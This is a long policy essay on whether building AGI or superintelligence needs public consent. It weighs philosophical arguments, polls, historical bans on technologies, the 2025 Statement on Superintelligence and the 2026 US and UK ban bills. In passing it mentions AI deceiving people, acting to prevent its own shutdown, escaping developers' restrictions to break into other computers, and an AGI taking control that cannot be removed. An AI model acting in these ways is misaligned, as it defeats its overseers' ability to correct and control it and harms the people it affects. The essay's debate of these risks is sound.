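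One objection is that the public could allow AGI but refuse to let it govern. The law already reserves some work for people, such as the final reading of a scan that Medicare pays for. Lazar and Pascal answer that decades of experience with automation show that people poorly supervise machines they have come to rely on. That is a problem for any law that keeps a person only nominally in charge. But a legislature could reserve the decisions themselves for people. Lazar and Pascal predict that voters would give those decisions up, which is plausible but uncertain, and their essay doesn't establish it.

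### Consent to a risk that other people impose

Another argument for asking the public is based on the danger. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström imagines a family in a taxi that has stopped at an opening drawbridge. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström thinks the head of an AI company has even more reason for restraint than the driver, because far more lives are at stake, nobody knows the probability of disaster, and the company head, unlike the driver, hasn't asked the people at risk.

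The medical rule that each patient must give informed consent does not transfer well to AGI. If every person on Earth had a veto, one refusal would stop AGI, and the same rule would stop almost any large engineering project. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that anything weaker than a veto should not be called informed consent, because people cannot opt out. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

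Some risks are small enough to impose on others without their permission, such as the slight danger that every driver poses to strangers. The computer scientist Aaronson has said that he would accept up to a 2% chance of human extinction from continued AI development, because AI might save humanity from other disasters. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98ⁿ, which falls below one half at the 35th. This objection doesn't apply to Aaronson's own limit, which covers AI development as a whole.

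Aaronson's willingness to take the risk also cannot decide the question for anyone else. People disagree about how much risk is tolerable, and a catastrophe would kill even those who think a 2% risk is too high.

The argument from danger is weaker than Lazar and Pascal's in one way, because it depends on how large one thinks the risk is. Häggström puts the current risk in double-digit percentages, but someone who thinks it is one in a billion will see nothing that requires consent. Lazar and Pascal's argument would apply even to a perfectly safe AGI, if people might let it govern them.

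### Whose consent counts, and whether governments have given it

Under an old Roman maxim, what touches all should be decided by all. Samuel (2024), a journalist, applies it to superintelligence and to sending messages to aliens, who might be hostile. Taken literally, the maxim would require about eight billion people to vote on AGI. No institution could hold such a vote, and many governments do not permit free elections. A vote in the United States alone would be more democratic than a decision by OpenAI's board, but it would leave out about 96% of humanity. An agreement among many governments is probably the nearest practical substitute, even though some do not answer to voters.

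Future people cannot vote. Häggström cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people may yet live on Earth, over a million times the present population. Voters today could respect future people's interests by avoiding irreversible decisions. This favours waiting, because a later generation could lift a ban on AGI but might be unable to remove an AGI that had taken control. However, waiting is also irreversible for anyone who dies before a cure arrives.

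Elected governments may already have consented to AGI research by allowing it. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, argues that AI does not need a special kind of legitimacy and that wider participation would duplicate the institutions people already have. He would rather make government agencies more democratic. On this view, Congress could restrict AGI research at any time, and its choice not to counts as the public's decision for now. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, wrote in 2025 that the Biden and Trump administrations had both used investment and executive power to help American companies in the race to AGI. Although the institute did not intend it, this strengthens the case that the government has consented, because it has helped the work as well as allowed it.

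But helping an industry compete is different from deciding that it should build AGI, and Häggström says no electorate has directly faced that question. His standard is too strict, because few elections are decided by a single technology and many voters know little about most of what governments do. A law passed after open debate would be enough. Legislators in the United States and Britain introduced bills on superintelligence in 2026, so legislatures can take up the question in the ordinary way.

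The claim that the public has consented by using the products, which Samuel lists among the objections to asking for a vote, is weak. Using ChatGPT to write an email does not commit anyone to AGI, and people who never use it have agreed to nothing. Jacobin's *Nobody Asked for AI* (2026) goes further and argues that investors, who have spent $1 trillion through the big technology companies, created the boom without consumer demand. That overstates the case, since investors were betting on demand and a great many people now use AI.

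Even if the public clearly approved the pursuit of AGI, it would still have a role. Lazar and Pascal distinguish democratic *inputs*, where a company invites opinions on questions it has chosen, from democratic *control*. Altman once spoke of letting people elect representatives to a governance board. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* quotes him and complains that no company has asked the public whether it wants chatbots. Anthropic did ask members of the public in 2023 what principles a model should follow, and it publishes the "constitution" it uses to train Claude. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that publishing the rules makes them transparent but does not give the company democratic authority to write them. Lazar and Pascal would also create a publicly funded developer with no investors to repay.

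### The freedom to do research

Liberals usually presume the opposite, that people may investigate and build what they like until someone shows that it does harm. McGarry (2026), in *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence*, compares AI to electricity and argues that "democratic control" really means control by whoever holds office, perhaps with the support of 50.1% of voters. He gives the example of the US Defense Department, which designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in February 2026 after the company objected to the use of its AI for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. McGarry says that particular officials did this for their own motives and that the American people had no part in it.

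The example is good evidence against letting officials direct what AI systems do, but weaker evidence against a law that bans everyone, including officials, from building one kind of system. Such a law would still give officials power they could abuse, because somebody would have to inspect data centres. Lazar, who shares some of this concern, warns that governments may avoid the worst risks of AGI by centralising authority in ways that undermine liberal values.

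Leaving AGI to companies could concentrate power even more. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that a privately built AGI would by default serve the chief executive or the company's governing structure, and that a chief executive might be able to use it to outwit the board and ignore the shareholders. People who distrust unchecked power therefore have reason to worry about chief executives as well as politicians.

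Liberal societies also make exceptions to the presumption. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, because patients cannot undo any harm it does. The case for prior approval of AGI is at least as strong if its failures could be irreversible. But companies can look for new medicines without a public vote, and the regulator steps in when they want to test one on people. In the same way, governments could leave AGI research free and require approval for particular systems, as Aguirre's tiers do.

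That compromise is harder to apply to AI. The last stage of the research is training the model, and a company can then use the model internally without selling it, as OpenAI did with the unreleased system behind its October mathematics results. Approval would therefore have to come before training, which would make it similar to the permission Lazar and Pascal want.

### Whether AGI is a goal worth approving

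Other critics think AGI is a badly chosen goal, whoever approves it. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that talk of AGI worsens six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals.

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | A shared word hides disagreement about the goal | News stories repeat predictions about "AGI" without defining it |
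| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts produce claims that nobody can test | Researchers call a model's ability to link objects with their setting "imagination" |
| Presuming value-neutrality | People treat political choices as technical ones | Definitions of intelligence that rely only on statistics |
| Goal lottery | Luck or incentives decide which goal wins, regardless of merit | Developers chase top benchmark scores that poorly predict real usefulness |
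| Generality debt | Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to postpone deciding what it is for | A system meant for "any environment" has no normal conditions to test it in |
| Normalised exclusion | The people affected and experts in other fields have no say | The media report that AI will replace experts without asking those experts |

The concern about values is easiest to see in definitions of AGI. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, observe that OpenAI's Charter measures AGI by "economically valuable work", which implies that other work matters less. A parent's care for a child at home would not count. Google DeepMind's levels of AGI leave out physical tasks, whereas Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. In December 2024, reporters revealed that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on an even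 narrower standard, under which AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

This is a practical problem for Lazar and Pascal, because a public vote on "AGI", like a ban, would have to name specific abilities. Otherwise, some people would be voting on an AI that does office work without tiring and others on a machine that could overthrow the government.

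The AI Now Institute objects instead that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments". If AGI will solve every problem, it can justify any harm along the way. The institute's example is Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who dismissed worries about data centres' energy use by arguing that people are not organised to solve climate change, so AGI offers the best chance. But governments already know many ways to cut emissions. The harder problem is agreeing on who should pay, and AGI would not necessarily solve it.

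The institute also argued that AGI was much further off than companies claimed. It cited an early 2025 survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and scholars who held that large models can only remix what people have already made. The second point looks weaker now that general-purpose models have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But the complaint about Schmidt's reasoning does not depend on AGI being far away.

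Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the defence that researchers could keep AGI as a goal and define it better. They credit Google DeepMind's researchers with a serious attempt, but reply that a field as broad as AI should have many specific goals, and that the words "general" and "intelligence" will encourage hype however carefully anyone defines them.

A stronger defence is that pursuing generality has worked. Companies aiming for AGI built models that overtook specialised systems in mathematics and that people use for tasks the developers never listed. If funders had paid only for specific goals, they might have got more programs like AlphaFold and nothing like GPT-6 Astra. A vague goal can also be useful. "Curing cancer" covers hundreds of diseases, but it has attracted money and talent to all of them. This is a good argument for having pursued generality so far, but it does not show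 that the next step is safe or that a company is entitled to take it on everyone's behalf.

### The claim that nobody can stop it

Consent means little unless people can also refuse, and many legislators have heard that refusal is impossible. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, mentioned that some experts wanted a pause but said, "I don't think it's going to happen."

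Leach points out that the industry described AI as unstoppable and also as so fragile that heavy regulation would stifle it. A company could reconcile these claims by saying that strict American rules would only move the work abroad. That argument is about foreign competition, which a treaty might address.

Predictions of this kind can help make themselves true. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical study, argues that believing AGI will transform society creates pressure to build it first. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compares essays that Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published in 2024. Both men present AGI as the next stage of history, give their own companies a central part in it, and say little about futures in which other institutions set the pace. Barkett examines only the essays, so his study cannot show how many readers they persuaded.

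Amodei has since argued, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), that the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI is "fundamentally untenable". The recipe is simple, he says, because powerful AI emerges from enough data and computation. If one company stopped, others would build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, and he sees no way to persuade them to stop or to enforce an agreement.

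But Amodei also wants democracies to deny those countries advanced chips, which he thinks would slow them by a few years and give everyone else time to be careful. If a shortage of chips can slow China, it could slow American companies too. His argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that no country can safely stop alone and that a pause based on chips would eventually end.

The same disagreement appears in the replies to *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025), which argues that building AGI is a choice. The researcher Carl Shulman wrote that the American and Chinese governments could each restrain their own companies if they took the danger seriously enough. But he opposed a pause by the United States alone, because it would shrink the American lead and leave less time for safety work when the most dangerous systems arrive. Another commenter doubted that the lead would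 shrink, since Chinese developers partly depend on copying American models and might slow down as well.

Matthew Barnett, also replying to Sharpe, denied that the companies are trapped in a race. He argued that extinction would kill their founders too, so if they continue, they must think the risk is worth taking. If he is right, better evidence of danger might stop them without a treaty. But the founders' incentives differ from the public's, because they risk their lives like everyone else but stand to gain far more wealth and influence if AGI goes well.

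### Technologies that people held back, and ones they did not

Lazar and Pascal cite human cloning as their evidence that a society can decline a technology. It is one of several precedents, and not all of them support this claim.

| Technology | What people tried to prevent | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | The birth of a cloned baby | No confirmed case, although Chinese researchers had cloned monkeys by 2018 |
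| Recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms) | Certain experiments, from 1974 | Scientists observed the halt, then resumed under safety guidelines |
| Mirror life | The creation of a living mirror-image organism | Nobody has made one |
| Nuclear weapons | Their spread beyond five countries, under a 1968 treaty | Nine countries have them |
| Biological weapons | Their development and storage, under a 1972 treaty | The Soviet Union signed, then ran a huge secret programme |
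| Strong encryption | Its export from the United States | The software spread abroad, and the government relaxed most of its limits in 2000 |

Cloning is a poor guide to AGI because so few people wanted it. A cloned baby would give its parents little they could not get in other ways, and would have no military use. By contrast, Amodei thinks AI could earn trillions of dollars a year.

The halt on recombinant DNA restrained a far more valuable technology. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, scientists agreed on guidelines that prohibited the most dangerous experiments, such as copying genes from highly infectious organisms, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) reports that everyone observed the moratorium. But most of the research continued, and by 1982 people with diabetes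 could inject insulin made by engineered bacteria. Asilomar is therefore a precedent for pausing a technology until it is safer, as Aguirre proposes, rather than for giving it up. But scientists had to wait only months, whereas making AGI safe might take decades.

Mirror life resembles the choice between tools and AGI more closely. Living things use "left-handed" amino acids and "right-handed" DNA, each of which has a mirror-image form that life does not use. Mirror molecules could make longer-lasting drugs, but a whole mirror bacterium might spread unchecked because immune systems may not recognise it. In December 2024, scientists called for a moratorium on creating such organisms. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that nobody can make one yet and that AI may speed up the work. The moratorium has therefore required little sacrifice so far, and it won't really be tested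 until a laboratory could succeed.

The failures had different causes. Anyone could copy encryption software for almost nothing, so one leak was enough to spread it. The treaty on biological weapons had no inspectors, and a weapons laboratory can look like an ordinary one. The limits on nuclear weapons held better, partly because enriching uranium takes large plants and specialised equipment that inspectors can look for.

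As with encryption software, nobody can recall a trained AI model once people have downloaded it. Training a frontier model is more like enriching uranium, because it requires huge data centres and chips that very few companies can make. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* bases its case for monitoring on this concentration, and identifies more efficient training methods as the main threat to that approach. People learn from far less data than current models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist, and a developer who found one might need far fewer chips.

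AI also lacks the clear boundary that made cloning easy to prohibit. A cloned baby has either been born or not, but developers can approach AGI in small steps, each profitable. A limit on training larger models is therefore more likely to succeed than a ban on models people already have. Even that limit would probably require the United States and China to agree.

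## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and public opinion

Lazar and Pascal think companies need the public's permission to pursue AGI. On 22 October 2025, Aguirre's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, launched a campaign with a similar demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and "strong public buy-in".

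The ban would cover AI that significantly outperforms everyone at essentially all cognitive tasks. It would not cover AGI that only matched people, so someone could sign the statement and still want AGI. That position may be hard to maintain, since an AGI that could do AI research might soon produce a superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, gives a much shorter version of Aguirre's case for Tool AI, contrasting superintelligence with AI tools that could "help solve our most pressing challenges".

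The first signatories had little in common beyond their support for the statement. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* lists five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time and several religious leaders among the signatories, and calls the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

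More than 50,000 people signed the statement in the first weeks. The total later passed 71,000, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, and the Future of Life Institute has since listed 134,015, or about one person in 60,000 worldwide. The count reflects how many people the organisers reached and persuaded, and is almost no evidence of what everyone else thinks.

The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign the 2025 statement at its launch. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it did not ask them to stop anything. Amodei later argued that other developers would simply continue, which is one reason to refuse. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, criticised the 2025 statement as too vague to turn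 into policy.

### Judging when to lift the ban

Ball's criticism of the statement's wording is fair, because the text doesn't specify who would decide whether either condition had been met, or what the threshold would be. If 90% of AI researchers thought a superintelligence would be safe, some people would call that a broad consensus, and others would point out that the remaining 10% might be right. Who counts as a researcher also matters, because many of those who know most about the newest models work for the companies that want to build superintelligence.

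The first condition also requires scientists to predict how companies will behave. Scientists might agree that a method of control works but doubt that every company would use it properly. They might also need to build a superintelligence to find out whether the method works on one. The mathematical guarantees that Bengio and Aguirre hope for would reduce this problem, but nobody has them yet.

A government could make the condition workable by appointing a panel, publishing the highest chance of catastrophe it would accept, and requiring nine-tenths of the panel to agree that a particular design's risk is below that figure. Choosing the panel and the figure would still be political.

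"Strong public buy-in" could mean a poll, a referendum or a law, in one country or many. "Strong" suggests more than 51%, but a supporter and an opponent of superintelligence could easily disagree about whether 60% was enough. The ban would remain until they agreed, so the statement favours caution whenever opinion is divided. Polls are the only evidence so far of what large numbers of people want, though they cannot settle a question like this by themselves.

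### The institute's own poll

The Future of Life Institute published a poll three days before the statement. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of "Expert-level AI", autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. They later read one of "Superhuman AI", which significantly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. The poll avoided the term AGI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) and the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) give the results.

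| View of how development should go | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Developers should wait until it is proven safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Companies should develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |
| Views that the pollsters classed as "ambiguous" | 22% | 16% |

The first two rows for superhuman AI add up to 64%, the figure the institute publicises most. It combines people who want to wait with people who never want superhuman AI. Proof of safety would satisfy only the first group. If the 30% who never want superhuman AI did not change their minds, support would reach at most 70% even after scientists had proved it safe. People might then still dispute whether the public had bought in, as the statement's second condition requires.

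The institute also reports that only 5% support the status quo, and the blogger thezvi repeats the comparison of 64% with 5% in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. But that 5% includes only people who want development "as quickly as possible". Building AI through normal business processes is also part of the status quo, so the fairer figure is 16% or 17%, which is still a small minority.

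The descriptions may have influenced the answers. Before giving their views on superhuman AI, respondents read that many researchers believe it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. They also read that supporters expect "enormous benefits" and critics warn of "extreme risks". This wording is more balanced than that of many campaign polls, but the short timeline gave respondents a reason to favour delay that most would not have thought of on their own.

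Many respondents also agreed with conflicting proposals. When asked about each approach to regulation separately, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove safety. Regulating AI like software was more popular than the pause, so at least 28% must have supported both, although software companies do not normally have to pause until they prove their products safe. Among people who work in AI, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, yet 52% also supported unrestricted development. Some people evidently agree with whatever sounds reasonable, so support for any single policy is probably less firm than the percentages suggest.

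Bryson Gillette also found that people who scored higher on 16 questions about what AI can already do were more cautious. Among high scorers, 71% wanted expert-level AI delayed or never built, compared with 45% of low scorers. But the test partly measured worry, because its correct answers included some that give people more reason to worry, such as that AI can deceive people and can act to prevent its own shutdown. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more open to letting technology companies decide.

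Curing diseases was the most widely accepted reason to develop expert-level AI, with 83% of respondents calling it a good reason, and 70% said the same of faster economic growth. Most people therefore want the benefits expected from AGI, even though most don't want companies to build it under present conditions. People who hold both views would face much less of a dilemma if narrow AI or other tools could deliver the cures.

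### Polls without a campaign behind them

Polling organisations that do not campaign on AI have mostly asked about "AI" in general. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute, interviewed 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held this view. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, asked about human survival.

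Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) and Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describe two other polls, in which people had to choose between caution and progress. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes the most recent poll on superintelligence itself, which also appears to be Bryson Gillette's work.

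| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, May 2025 | Developing AI slowly and getting it right, or quickly despite mistakes | 77% slowly, 23% quickly |
| Rutgers University, August 2026 | Strict regulation because of the risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% strict, 25% minimal |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | The pace of AI development in the United States | 64% too fast, 8% too slow, about a quarter right |
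| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | A possible threat from AI to human survival | 73% concerned |
| Voters' poll in Mousicos, October 2026 | Companies building superintelligent AI | Over half opposed |

The answer options explain some of these differences. The Axios Harris poll had no middle answer, so people who were content with the present pace had to pick a side. The AP-NORC poll offered "about right", and roughly a quarter of respondents chose it. A teacher who thinks chatbots have spread through schools too quickly might also tell AP-NORC that AI is moving too fast without having any view about AGI.

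CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. This can be consistent with the 64% who told Bryson Gillette that they wanted an immediate pause "until it is proven safe", because that wording lets people support a pause and still expect to get the technology, whereas "stop" sounds permanent. A politician calling for a ban could accurately quote one poll, and an opponent could accurately quote the other.

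Comparisons over time are risky for the same reason. In a YouGov poll from March 2025, 37% of Americans were concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race. Quinnipiac's 73% is almost double that, and concern may well have grown. But a "threat to human survival" is milder than the end of the human race, and the two pollsters use different samples and answer scales.

Campaigns can also choose questions that most people would answer the same way. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 1,004 likely voters, who had to choose between pairs of opposing statements. Its *New Poll* (2026) reports that more than eight in ten backed human oversight of AI and wanted companies held accountable for harm. Both views are compatible with wanting to build superintelligence.

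Competition with China is the usual argument against slowing AI development, but it persuades fewer people than one might expect. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. In the institute's poll, which didn't name China, 60% thought that competing with other countries was a good reason to develop expert-level AI. But people could rate each aim separately, so they could favor both control and competition. These answers don't show whether they would still want a pause if China kept developing AI.

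Americans also don't agree on who should decide. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents most often chose international scientific organisations, followed by national regulators. A Fox News poll in December 2025 found voters divided between Congress and the technology industry. This slightly complicates Lazar and Pascal's position, because people may have the right to decide about AGI but prefer to leave the decision to experts, though they could still choose which experts.

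All of these polls are American, so they leave out most of the people a superintelligence would affect.

### How much voters care

Voters can oppose superintelligence and still vote entirely on other issues, such as the price of groceries, and most seem to have done something like that in the congressional elections of 3 November 2026. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran ranked highest in Gallup's survey, reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) found that 84% of registered voters considered the economy very important to their vote.

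*Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an AP-NORC survey in which AI came well behind the economy and living costs. It also cites a poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community, and Ortutay and Sanders write that data centres featured prominently in major races. So voters did respond to AI, but often to data centres near their homes. That opposition could slow AGI by making computation scarcer, but it would slow a data centre for weather forecasting just as much.

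Even voters who cared most about AI would have had trouble expressing that through their vote. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. The 2026 elections fell far short of the informed vote on AI risk that Häggström wants, so their result is very weak evidence about whether Americans consent to AGI.

### What AI researchers think

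The statement's other condition depends on scientists. The best evidence about their views on pursuing AGI is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. The survey, conducted for a March 2025 panel report on the future of AI research, received 475 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. The AI Now Institute cited this survey for researchers' doubts about scaling up current methods.

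77% of respondents preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly. This supports the view of Blili-Hamelin and colleagues that AGI is the wrong goal for the field. But the first option was rather easy to choose, because few researchers would say they want an unacceptable balance. Someone who wants to build AGI carefully could also have chosen either answer.

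However, 70% of the researchers opposed halting research aimed at AGI until people could fully control such systems. If everyone answered both questions, at least 47% ranked AGI below safety and also opposed halting work on it. These views are compatible, because a scientist can think a goal is overrated without wanting the government to forbid it. "Fully control" is also a demanding standard that even some supporters of a pause might reject.

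The survey shows that researchers in early 2025 had no consensus in favour of stopping AGI research, but their preference for continuing it did not mean they agreed the result would be safe. Nor does the survey measure support for the institute's statement, since it came seven months earlier and asked about research on AGI, not about building superintelligence. The respondents' doubts about current methods may also have made a halt seem unnecessary, and some may have changed their minds after the results of 2026.

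Some of the people building the most advanced models now want at least the option of slowing down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories, some of them senior executives, asked the US government in July to help build the tools for a slowdown. Their request deserves weight because they know the technology well and their employers profit from it. But they were self-selected, like the AAAI's respondents, so the number of signatures doesn't show what the rest of the staff think.

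### Asking people after they have studied the question

Many people who answer ordinary polls about AGI have thought about it for only a few minutes. In a citizens' assembly, the organisers choose members by lot, give them time with experts on different sides, and ask them for recommendations. A deliberative poll is similar, but the organisers ask the same questions before and after to measure how opinions change.

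In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll with more than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read briefing material, talked in small online groups and asked experts questions. They became somewhat more positive about AI. But the poll was about how chatbots should behave, so it did not test whether informed people want anyone to build AGI. The Future of Life Institute's "Pro-Human Assembly" in 2026 was a one-day meeting of leaders and advocates in Washington, not an assembly of ordinary citizens.

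In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes an assembly on the right subject. She wants its members to reflect the diversity of humanity and to be independent of both AI companies and national governments. An assembly of 1,000 people drawn in proportion to population would include about 40 Americans and more than 170 people each from India and China. This would correct the polls' American bias, but the Chinese government would have to let its citizens take part and speak freely.

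An assembly would be especially useful for distinguishing people who want to wait from those who never want superintelligence. Its members could ask what "proven safe" means, hear which diseases specialised systems might cure without AGI, and consider what to do if another country refused to stop. They might become more cautious, as the high scorers in the institute's poll were, or more favourable, as the participants in Meta's were. Their recommendation would bind nobody unless governments had agreed beforehand to act on it.

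## The 2026 bills to ban superintelligence in the United States and Britain

In September 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain introduced bills to ban superintelligence. Unlike a citizens' assembly's recommendations, these would be binding if passed. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Neither had become law by December. Unlike the Future of Life Institute's statement, the bills had to define superintelligence precisely enough for a court.

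### A permanent ban, a pause and a new department

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September and published the text on 23 September. It would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence and pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The pause would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. Companies would then need its charter to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it.

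The bill would pause work on models at 10²⁵ operations, a level at which Aguirre would only make companies report them. His cap is a hundred times higher. Grok 4 used about 50 times the bill's threshold in 2025, so the pause would stop work on practically every new frontier model. The pause is meant to be temporary but has no end date, and a later Congress could make it last indefinitely by refusing to fund the department.

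The department would monitor frontier systems from development onwards, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means dissolving the company. The bill would also commit the United States to preventing superintelligence everywhere, through treaties, work with allies, and export controls.

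Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A developer could go to prison for ignoring a risk without meaning to build anything illegal. That is harsh, but developers often don't know what a model can do until they have trained it. If prosecutors had to prove intent, almost any developer could say they hadn't expected the result.

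### Whether the American bill covers AGI

The sponsors' definition changed between the two dates. In their summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as AI with abilities that "match or exceed" human ones "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or AI that someone could easily modify to reach that level. This includes AGI, because a system that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks must match them at a broad range. It probably also includes GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on the day of the announcement, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Yet the same day's press release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described the banned systems as ones that "surpass human intelligence".

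The bill is closer to the press release. It defines superintelligence as AI that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, so the definition would not cover an AGI that only equalled people. Whether it covers Astra is less certain, because it doesn't specify which humans to compare Astra with. Astra may well beat the average adult at most written tasks, but it does not beat the best specialist in every field. Both versions also cover any AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, however broad its other abilities are.

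The bill also bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, so the change has less effect than it seems to. The first of the six listed characteristics is the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Others include hacking into computers, deceiving people, modifying its own functions, and helping someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. According to Reason, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of these.

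Models already on sale almost certainly do. The sponsors said in September that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Lawyers could dispute whether that counts as "greatly" speeding research up, but it would be harder to dispute that the models can deceive, since any chatbot that can play a bluffing game can deceive somebody.

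The bill would ban AGI in practice, even though its definition of superintelligence leaves AGI out, because a system that could do nearly every cognitive task could also do AI research and tell lies.

Most narrow AI would stay legal. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he was enthusiastic about "medical breakthroughs". Neither AlphaFold nor the mammogram reader Transpara beats people in most domains or has an obvious precursor ability. But a specialised virology model that could help design weapons would be banned, which addresses a gap Aguirre acknowledged in his own plan. A narrow program that designed much better AI chips might also be illegal, because it could greatly speed up AI research.

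### Arguments over the American bill

Casar says the most advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". Sanders argues that it is irresponsible to let companies make their products more advanced when their own leaders acknowledge losing control of them. The sponsors cite recent cases in which AI agents escaped their developers' restrictions and broke into other companies' computers.

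Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each said they would stop or pause development if a model became too dangerous for their safeguards. In its most interesting argument, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says the bill would hold them to this. That is a fair answer to anyone who finds the idea of stopping absurd. But the companies promised to stop under conditions they would judge themselves, whereas the bill would stop them all immediately, including any with good safeguards.

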